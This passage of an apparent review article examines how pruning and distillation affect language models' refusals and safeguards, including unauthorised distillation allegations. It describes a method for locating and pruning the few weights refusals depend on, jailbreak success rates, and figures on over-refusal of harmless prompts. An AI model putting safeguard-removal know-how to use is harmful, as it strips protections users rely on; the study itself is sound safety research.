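| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

Across the six models in the table, pruning 20 per cent of the weights removed 44 refusals and added 40, while 4-bit rounding removed 34 and added 46. These figures give little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that compression systematically weakens safeguards. Pruning was also not consistently worse than quantisation, since Mistral lost more refusals at 4 bits than at either level of pruning.

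The flips show that the modified models refuse different requests, but the refusal detector was crude. It counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with such a warning would have counted as safe.

### Removing weights on purpose

General pruning methods choose which weights to remove without measuring the effect on refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusals depend on. They scored the weights of Llama 2 chat models on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary tasks, then selected the weights that mattered only for refusals, about 3 per cent of the total. Removing these weights broke the refusals but left general ability largely intact. Anyone who can download a model could do the same.

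This is compatible with the Q-resafe experiment, in which Chen and colleagues had to update 60 per cent of the weights to repair a quantised Llama. A behaviour can involve many weights and still fail when a few of them are missing. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the critical weights didn't stop later fine-tuning from undoing the refusals, which suggests a model can learn to comply through other weights.

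Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used a similar score for the opposite purpose:

1. Send the model harmful prompts and use a classifier to sort its replies into safe and unsafe.
2. Choose 32 varied examples of each kind and calculate a Wanda score for every weight on each set, counting only the tokens in the replies.
3. Divide each weight's unsafe score by its safe score. The size of the weight nearly cancels out, so a high ratio mainly marks an input that is more active in unsafe replies.
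4. Find the weight matrix with the highest total among its top-scoring weights, and remove 10 per cent of its weights.
5. Recalculate and repeat until at least 3 per cent of the model's weights are gone.

The best version of the method tries removing parts of the model in several orders and keeps the candidates that become worse at predicting unsafe replies but stay good at predicting safe ones. The table shows results before and after pruning. The harmless prompts sound suspicious, and another model rated usefulness from 1 to 10.

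| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The abstract calls the loss of usefulness minimal, which is generous given a drop of about a point and a Mistral model that refuses nearly half of the harmless prompts. Some of the improvement in the Mistral models probably comes from refusing more prompts of every kind. That can't explain the Llama result, where unsafe replies and unnecessary refusals both fell. The pruned Mistral 7B also resisted deliberate attacks better. PAIR, an automated method of rewording requests, succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, down from 54.0.

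Wei and colleagues and Si and colleagues each removed roughly 3 per cent of a model's weights, but the effects on refusals were opposite because they chose different weights. Refusals collapsed when Wei and colleagues removed weights needed for refusing, and increased when Si and colleagues removed weights active in harmful replies. Magnitude and standard Wanda scores don't measure a weight's role in either behaviour, so any effect of pruning by these scores on refusals or bias is a side effect and can differ from model to model, as it did in the two general pruning studies.

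The number of weights removed also matters. Gemma gave stereotyped answers at almost the same rate after Rath and Maliakkal removed half its weights, but its answers were no better than guesses after they removed 70 per cent. The location of the removed weights can matter just as much. Mistral's usefulness score dropped to 2.70 when Si and colleagues removed 3 per cent of its weights uniformly in a single pass, compared with 7.13 for the step-by-step method. None of these studies tested all the criteria on one model with the same harmful requests, so the size of each effect remains uncertain.

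These experiments on language models also removed individual weights, whereas released models such as Ministral had whole layers removed and were then retrained at length. That retraining can restore refusals, weaken them or replace them with the teacher's, so researchers may learn little about the model people download by testing it before retraining.

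## How does a student model learn from a teacher?

NVIDIA and Mistral AI retrained their pruned models by distillation. What a student learns from distillation depends on whether it trains on the teacher's probabilities or only on the teacher's text, and on whether the teacher or the student writes the training text.

### Soft targets

In the early 2000s the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, which needed too much memory and time for many uses. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, presented a way to compress an ensemble into a smaller, faster model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the idea further and called their version distillation.

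Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good classifier is unlikely to mistake the car for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The label "BMW" tells a student nothing about this, whereas the classifier's probabilities show which categories look alike. Suppose the teacher's logits for the three categories are 4, 2 and 0. The softmax temperature determines how much the less likely categories stand out (figures rounded):

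| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

During distillation the teacher and the student both use the raised temperature, and afterwards the student runs at a temperature of 1. Very confident teachers need much higher temperatures, because the tiny probabilities they give to wrong answers otherwise barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, the 3 becomes half as likely as the 2, and the 7 about a third as likely.

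The full loss combines the teacher's probabilities with the correct label:

*L* = α *T*² *H*(*p*ᵀ, *q*ᵀ) + (1 − α) *H*(*y*, *q*)

Here *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*) is the cross-entropy, *p*ᵀ and *q*ᵀ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*, *q* is the student's distribution at a temperature of 1, and *y* is the correct label. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on the student's weights by a factor of about *T*², so the formula multiplies the teacher's term by *T*² to compensate. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when the label's term counted much less than the teacher's.

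Two students might both give "BMW" a probability of 0.87. The first matches the teacher exactly, while the second swaps the teacher's probabilities for "truck" and "carrot". The label term of the loss is 0.14 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. The teacher term, including the factor *T*², is higher for the second student by 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and by 0.62 at a temperature of 2.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors. A smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test after they corrected one parameter, its bias against answering "3". It had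 learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Language models can also pick up traits that are not apparent in their training data.

The best temperature depended on the student's size. With at least 300 units in each layer, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small student does better if it ignores the teacher's least likely answers.

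### Probabilities or text

A language model makes a prediction at every token, so developers can apply the same loss at every position in a text. Kim and Rush (2016) called this word-level distillation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on machine translation. It requires the teacher's probabilities, so the developer needs either the teacher's weights or an API that returns probabilities. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, the probabilities for one 10,000-token chain of reasoning take up 2.6 GB. Some methods therefore keep only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

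Kim and Rush also tried a method that uses only the teacher's text:

1. Train the teacher.
2. Have it translate every sentence in the training set, using a search for a highly probable translation.
3. Train the student on these translations as if they were the correct ones.

This sequence-level distillation is a crude approximation. In translation between German and English, the output found by the search had only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's total probability on average. The method still beat word-level distillation from English to German, and the two performed about equally well from Thai to English. The best student ran ten times as fast as its teacher with little loss of quality.

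DeepSeek trained its small R1 models on R1's written reasoning, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Anyone who can collect a model's replies can train a student this way, even if the developer never publishes the teacher's weights.

A student can also learn from a teacher's text when the two models have different vocabularies. Matching their probabilities is much harder, because the models split the same text into different tokens. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, assigned each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it begins with. If the student has a token for "bell" but none for "bells", the probability of "bells" goes to "bell". With three different teachers, this closed between 34 and 44 per cent of the gap in test scores between student and teacher.

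An early version did badly on programming, where one student's pass rate fell from 49 to 9 per cent. The student had learned how the teacher divides blank space into tokens, which has nothing to do with programming ability. Skipping positions that contained only spaces or tabs fixed the problem.

### Forward and reverse KL

The cross-entropy between teacher and student equals the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence D(teacher ‖ student), known as the forward KL. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL. Training on text sampled from the teacher also minimises the forward KL on average. Developers can also minimise D(student ‖ teacher), the reverse KL, and the choice matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly.

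Suppose a teacher answers a question in one of two good ways and almost never mixes them, and the student's probability distribution can have only one peak. That peak must fall either on one of the good answers or on a mixture of the two.

| | Answer A | Mixture | Answer B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Student with its peak in the middle | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
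| Student with its peak on A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.64 |

Forward KL favours the student with its peak in the middle, because it heavily penalises giving a low probability to anything the teacher often writes. Reverse KL favours the student that picks answer A, because it penalises writing what the teacher rarely writes. Neither student behaves like the teacher, since the first produces the bad mixture 40 per cent of the time and the second almost never gives answer B.

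A real language model can easily give two tokens equal probability at a single position, so the problem arises mainly over whole replies, because a small model can't reproduce every kind of reply that a large one might write. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose reverse KL in *MiniLLM* for this reason, arguing that a small student should write a few kinds of reply well rather than cover everything the teacher might write.

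### Training on the student's own text

A student that learns from the teacher's text is trained only to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it makes an error that the teacher never makes, it has to continue the reply from a situation that its training did not cover.

Longer replies make this worse because they contain more errors and each error has more text after it to spoil. If a student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers, it spoils about 48 tokens of a 1,000-token reply on average, but about 187 of a 2,000-token reply. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the usual remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert advises a learner on situations that its own actions have led to.

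On-policy distillation applies this to language models. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Start with a student that already writes reasonable replies, often because it has trained on the teacher's text.
2. Have the student reply to a batch of prompts, and record the probability *q* that it gave to each token it wrote.
3. Run the teacher over each reply once to get the probability *p* that it would have given to the same token.
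4. Score each token as ln *p* − ln *q*.
5. Adjust the student's weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
6. Repeat with new replies from the updated student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the score is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.6 when the teacher gives it 0.9. The average score over the student's own text is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher.

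*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, includes an example of such scoring. A small Qwen model was given a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer was zero because the ice cubes melt, but the model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

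Gu and colleagues had used a more elaborate version two years earlier, in which each token's score also counted the tokens after it. The scores were noisy, so the researchers separated out each token's immediate score. Some students earned high scores by repeating phrases, so the researchers drew every token from a mixture of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student. The sum also favoured very short replies, which could even be empty, so they divided the later scores by the length of the remaining text. Thinking Machines leaves the later tokens out of the score because it found that counting them did not help.

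*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method that lets developers vary the share of training text that the student writes and choose a divergence anywhere between forward and reverse KL. In one experiment the teacher and student were the same size, but only the teacher had trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher scored 20.5 per cent and the student 14.4. After distillation the student scored higher than its teacher, and it did best when it trained entirely on its own text.

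### How much computing does it save?

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but commonly gives one score to a whole reply. On-policy distillation scores every token, so each reply carries more information. Alibaba compared the two on its Qwen3 models, starting from a student already trained on a teacher's text. Thinking Machines reproduces the results, which include AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

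| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 6.8-point gap between the last two rows is about two problems. The difference in computing time is much more striking.

Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment and raised a student's score on AIME 2024 from 60 to 70 per cent. The company estimates that continued training on the teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. This estimate is less certain because the company extrapolated it from a trend instead of running the longer training.

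Thinking Machines also reports a 50- to 100-fold saving in compute when distillation copies what a model learned through reinforcement learning back into the model it was trained from. None of these figures includes the compute used to create the teacher. Thinking Machines explains that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy a strategy that has already been found. A developer without a suitable teacher still has to do the search.

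Distillation can also restore behaviour that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 per cent. On-policy distillation from the original model then raised the document score to 41 per cent and the instruction-following score to 83 per cent. The company did not report whether refusals recovered too.

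### Distillation in 2026

On-policy distillation is now a routine part of training large models, and many of the teachers are no bigger than their students. According to Hugging Face's overview, which draws on the developers' technical reports, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each subject, then distilled them all into a single model, DeepSeek-V4. NVIDIA used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Using separate teachers avoids training one model on each subject in turn, which tends to damage the skills it learned earlier.

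For GLM-5, the teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and distilling from it restored abilities lost in later stages of training. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used no separate teacher for Composer 2.5. It added a hint to the model's prompt and trained the model to match the resulting predictions when the hint was absent.

The student in distillation can be a developer's main model rather than a small copy of a larger, well-known one. Its teachers may be internal versions that the public never uses.

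### Why on-policy distillation fails

The token score has no lower limit. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it one in a hundred million, the score is about −16, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, compared several remedies on a 1.5-billion-weight model:

| Training | Average on three mathematics tests |
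|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 46.8% |
| Limiting extreme scores | 47.9% |
| Ignoring tokens with extreme scores | 47.7% |
| Using forward KL for those tokens | 49.0% |
| Full method | 49.9% |

The full method randomly chooses whether to use each score, and is less likely to use it when the teacher gives the token a much lower probability than the student does. It also has the student continue some replies that the teacher began. Forward KL works here only as a supplement. When Xing and colleagues used it alone, calculated over just the teacher's most likely tokens, the average fell to 1.4 per cent.

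Forward KL helps because it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities directly, so the student learns which tokens to write instead of a bad one. A negative score only marks a token as bad. Song and Zheng explain that the update then raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them, so a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes gets only a tiny increase.

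Reverse KL also makes students' output less varied. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) counted the positions where a model's choice of next token was highly uncertain, with an entropy of at least 1.0 (roughly an even choice among three tokens). These made up 18.5 per cent of positions in the teacher's text but 6.8 per cent in the student's.

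Uncertain teachers also make training less stable. In a toy problem with 80 options, the student's most probable option changed about 7 times when the teacher was confident and 84 times when it was not. Jin and colleagues therefore added forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8. When students had eight attempts at each mathematics problem, this raised the share solved at least once by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, with the largest gain in the largest student.

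A teacher that scores higher than its student can still make the student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-weight student that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics. When they distilled it from its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained. It fell to the same level when they used a 7-billion-weight teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The student had copied how its teachers predicted each next token, which was almost the same for both.

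Li and colleagues conclude that teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning and that the teacher must know something new to the student. The overlap between the two models' most likely tokens rose from 72 to 91 per cent in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones. They also found that the teacher's scores became less reliable later in a reply, which could limit the method for very long tasks.

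The most common remedy is to train the student on the teacher's text first. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) found that this could make the on-policy stage work much better, even when it barely changed accuracy on new problems. Without it, a weak student could learn the teacher's token-by-token preferences while its replies as a whole became incoherent. This happened because each update changed what the student wrote next, and the teacher then had to correct text that was too poor to fix.

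### When does a stronger teacher make a worse student?

Strong teachers can also do harm in ordinary distillation on fixed text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, used distillation in place of normal pretraining on web text, varying the sizes of both models and the amount of data. They fitted a formula of the form

*L*ₛ ≈ *f*(*N*ₛ, *D*ₛ, *L*ₜ)

where *L*ₛ is the student's cross-entropy on new text, *N*ₛ its number of weights, *D*ₛ the number of tokens in its training, and *L*ₜ the teacher's cross-entropy. Within the family of models they studied, the teacher's size and training mattered only through *L*ₜ.

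For a student of fixed size with a fixed amount of training, a better teacher improves the student up to a point, after which a still better teacher makes it worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. Which teacher is best also depends on how much the student is trained. Large teachers cost more to run, so a developer with a limited budget may do better with a weaker teacher and more training tokens.

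*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes a simpler rule, in which the student's size alone determines the best size of teacher. The researchers looked for this rule by pruning small models, distilling each original into its pruned version, and extrapolating to larger models. Such a rule would save developers much trial and error. But if the best teacher also depends on how long the student trains, as Busbridge and colleagues found, developers can't choose a teacher from the student's size alone.

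The formula from *Distillation Scaling Laws* predicts how well the student models ordinary text, which is different from how closely it copies its teacher.

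## Does a distilled student keep the teacher's abilities and safeguards?

Fidelity is how often a student gives the same output as its teacher, whether or not the output is right. A student can score well on a benchmark while its fidelity is low, so a good score doesn't show that it will refuse what its teacher refuses.

### Good scores, different answers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured fidelity mainly in image classifiers. On handwritten digits, an easy task, students gave the same answer as their teacher more than 99 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best student agreed with its teacher, an ensemble of five networks, on 86 per cent of the test images.

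Some of that agreement would exist without distillation. Two models that are 75 and 95 per cent accurate must agree on at least 70 per cent of questions, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared each teacher with students that had learned from a different teacher. These students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Small size does not explain why the students failed to match their teacher. Students with the same design as the teacher could in principle copy it exactly, but they agreed with it on fewer than 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images, even after the researchers added many artificial training images.

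The students failed to match their teachers because training got stuck. In a test with a smaller network, the student matched its teacher on 79 per cent of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. The researchers then started some students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. Training still got stuck when the teacher's share was 25 per cent or less, but at 37.5 per cent the students agreed with the teacher almost completely. If language models behave in the same way, a pruned model that starts from its teacher's weights, such as a Ministral, may copy its teacher more closely than a Qwen model trained on text generated by R1.

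Higher fidelity did not always mean higher accuracy. When teacher and student had the same design, students trained on little data were more accurate than their teacher, but they lost that lead as their predictions matched the teacher's more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated (its confidence best matched how often it was right) but not always the most accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a closer link on small datasets, where students with higher fidelity gained more accuracy from distillation, though fidelity never reached 100 per cent.

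Stanton and colleagues also found low fidelity in a model that classified film reviews. The nearest evidence for models that write text comes from Li, Zuo and colleagues, who found that student models differed from their teachers in some of their most likely tokens even after successful on-policy distillation.

### What reasoning students gain and lose

DeepSeek's R1 students gained much of their teacher's ability from training on its text alone. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that a Qwen student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. The same Qwen base model reached only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the distilled student scored 57.2 per cent and R1 scored 65.9 per cent.

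Factual knowledge transfers less well. The Ministral models beat their parent at mathematics but not at factual recall. A student can learn a method from thousands of worked solutions that use it, but it can't learn a fact from training text that never mentions it. A smaller model also has less room to store facts.

There is less evidence about calibration in language models. The on-policy students that Jin, Min and colleagues studied were uncertain much less often than their teacher. A student that makes more mistakes than its teacher should be uncertain more often, so this finding is a reason to check a student's confidence separately from its accuracy.

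Students may also copy the look of reasoning without all of its function. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares an R1 student built on an 8-billion-weight Llama with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Whether the student refused depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b's decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that the student learned "the form of deliberation without its full function" because it imitated R1's reasoning instead of discovering through reward which reasoning works. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two models differ in many other ways. But safety researchers often study R1 students because they are open, and findings from these students may not apply to models trained differently.

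### Refusals before and after distillation

A student can refuse too little because its training text contains no refusals, because training damages refusals it had already learned, or because its teacher refuses too little.

Suppose a developer trains a student on a teacher's solutions to 100,000 mathematics problems. The student has little chance to learn when to refuse, because a teacher that refuses every request for help with a weapon could write much the same solutions as one that refuses none. If the student began as a base model, its developer has to teach it refusals some other way.

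Distillation can make a student worse at refusing harmful requests, even if it already refused them before. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distilling several families of chat models on harmless instructions made the students more useful, but they also complied with more harmful requests. The prompt template, which is the fixed text placed around each request, made this compliance problem worse. The researchers used only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They expect the same effect when developers train all the weights, though its size may differ.

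Distillation can weaken a student's safeguards even when the teacher is safe and the aim is to pass its safety on. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to train smaller chat models to resist jailbreaks in several languages. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher 3.1 per cent of the time. The success rate against Google's Gemma 2 2B rose from 5.0 per cent before distillation to 19.7 per cent afterwards, averaged over several training runs. The rate against Llama 3 8B rose only from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent. The most likely cause is damage to the students' earlier safety training, since the teacher itself resisted nearly all the jailbreaks.

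A distilled model can refuse less often without doing more harm, for example by answering a loaded question sensibly instead of declining it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six models before and after distillation. Refusals and responsible replies fell significantly, especially on questions about discrimination, but most of the models also gave fewer harmful replies. In one comparison, the highest harm rate among the models dropped from 17.8 to 7.6 per cent.

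A student that closely copies its teacher will refuse requests about as often as the teacher does. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) gives refusal rates for a pair of Gemma 3 models before on-policy distillation. With one prompt template, the teacher refused 32 per cent of harmless requests and the student 10 per cent, so copying the teacher would have made the student refuse more. With another template, the teacher refused 12 per cent and the student 19.5 per cent, so copying would have made the student refuse fewer. By the same reasoning, if a teacher often complies with harmful requests, a student that copies it closely will often comply too. None of these experiments varied only the strength of the teacher's safeguards, so it is unclear how much weak safeguards in the teacher weaken the student's in practice.

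A student can learn from a teacher without inheriting its faults. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students trained with it through on-policy distillation became safer without refusing harmless requests as the teacher did.

Restoring refusals after distillation can weaken a student's abilities. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training an R1 student on safety data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved its safety by 25.3 per cent, but reasoning got noticeably worse whenever the safety data came from a different model family. Models kept their reasoning ability when trained on refusals they had written themselves in response to an added instruction to refuse. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on its own text does little damage to its safety.

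### Why filters stay behind

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and its provider runs a filter that blocks 95 per cent of those answers. Users of the complete system then get harmful answers to 0.5 per cent of these requests. A student that copied the model perfectly would give harmful answers to 10 per cent, 20 times as often. Training on the model's replies adjusts the student's weights but doesn't add the filter, which is a separate program.

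When the teacher's provider uses a filter to block a reply, the student's developer may get nothing to train on. If the filter returns a standard refusal, the developer can include it in the training set, and the student may learn to refuse similar requests. But a jailbreak may get round this trained refusal, whereas the teacher's provider also has the filter to check whatever the teacher writes.

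Instructions in a prompt are different because they affect the text the model writes. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to behave as if a hint were present, which shows that distillation can build a prompt's effect into the weights. A student can therefore pick up some of the caution that a provider's fixed safety instructions produce, if the training text includes replies that show that caution.

### Distillation without consent

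Developers can also train a student on the outputs of another company's model without permission. Most of the public evidence about this comes from the companies that object to it and from the US government.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on reasoning, coding and using software tools. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers, which supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month.

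Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures from the report:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
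| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It alleged that Moonshot had sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot customers over ten days and presented the replies to them as Kimi's. If so, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at that time may have been testing Claude.

These numbers don't measure how much any model learned from Claude, since the companies may not have trained on everything they collected. But distillation needs fairly few examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 to train its R1 students, so even Anthropic's February total would be about 20 times as many.

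In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says that the Chinese government probably knew and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that in one of the most recent cases, Z.ai allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

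At least one detail in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek versions, but they don't say so.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had made this accusation in July, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In its September report, Anthropic mentions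 only one distillation case that involved Fable or its Mythos-class models. Infobae describes an abandoned attempt by Zhipu to distil Fable. If this is the case Anthropic mentions, its report does not support the accusation about K3.

Chinese officials reject the charges. In *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026), embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

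American developers face complaints about their own training data. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

### Do these students lack safeguards?

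In February, Anthropic wrote that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", then said more cautiously that such models are unlikely to retain them. It gave no test results. The claim is plausible because prompts about coding and tool use would draw few refusals from Claude for a student model to learn from. However, a company that trains on Claude's replies can also add its own safety training.

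Independent tests have found that DeepSeek's models have weak safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested three of them in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. NIST gives no rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, so the 94 per cent figure doesn't show that the model had no safeguards.

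TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' APIs. CAISI probably could not do this with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If it used an API for them, filters may account for some of the gap between the American and DeepSeek models. But the American group also included gpt-oss, which anyone can download, so publishing a model's weights does not seem to explain the gap by itself.

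DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, was about eight months behind the frontier in capabilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused harmful requests made directly, but its safeguards failed almost completely under attack. Even a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked without changes.

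Kimi K3 did worse on cyber operations. NIST reports that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. TechInformed adds that the closed American models were tested without the system-level safeguards that are switched on in their public versions. The test therefore compares the models' abilities fairly but understates how well protected the American products are.

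K3's abilities had gaps as well. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. But in 41 tasks it never reached the hardest stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest comparison models reached that stage in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. The results would fit a student that had learned common methods from examples and could not go beyond them, but this explanation assumes that Moonshot distilled K3.

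None of these evaluations can show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. The Chinese developers may have done less safety training than their American competitors, and NIST's summary of the 2025 DeepSeek tests doesn't mention distillation. To find out whether distillation weakens safeguards, researchers would have to take two copies of one base model, train only one on Claude's replies, give both the same safety training, and compare how they respond to the same harmful requests.

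## Can a student inherit traits that its training data do not show?

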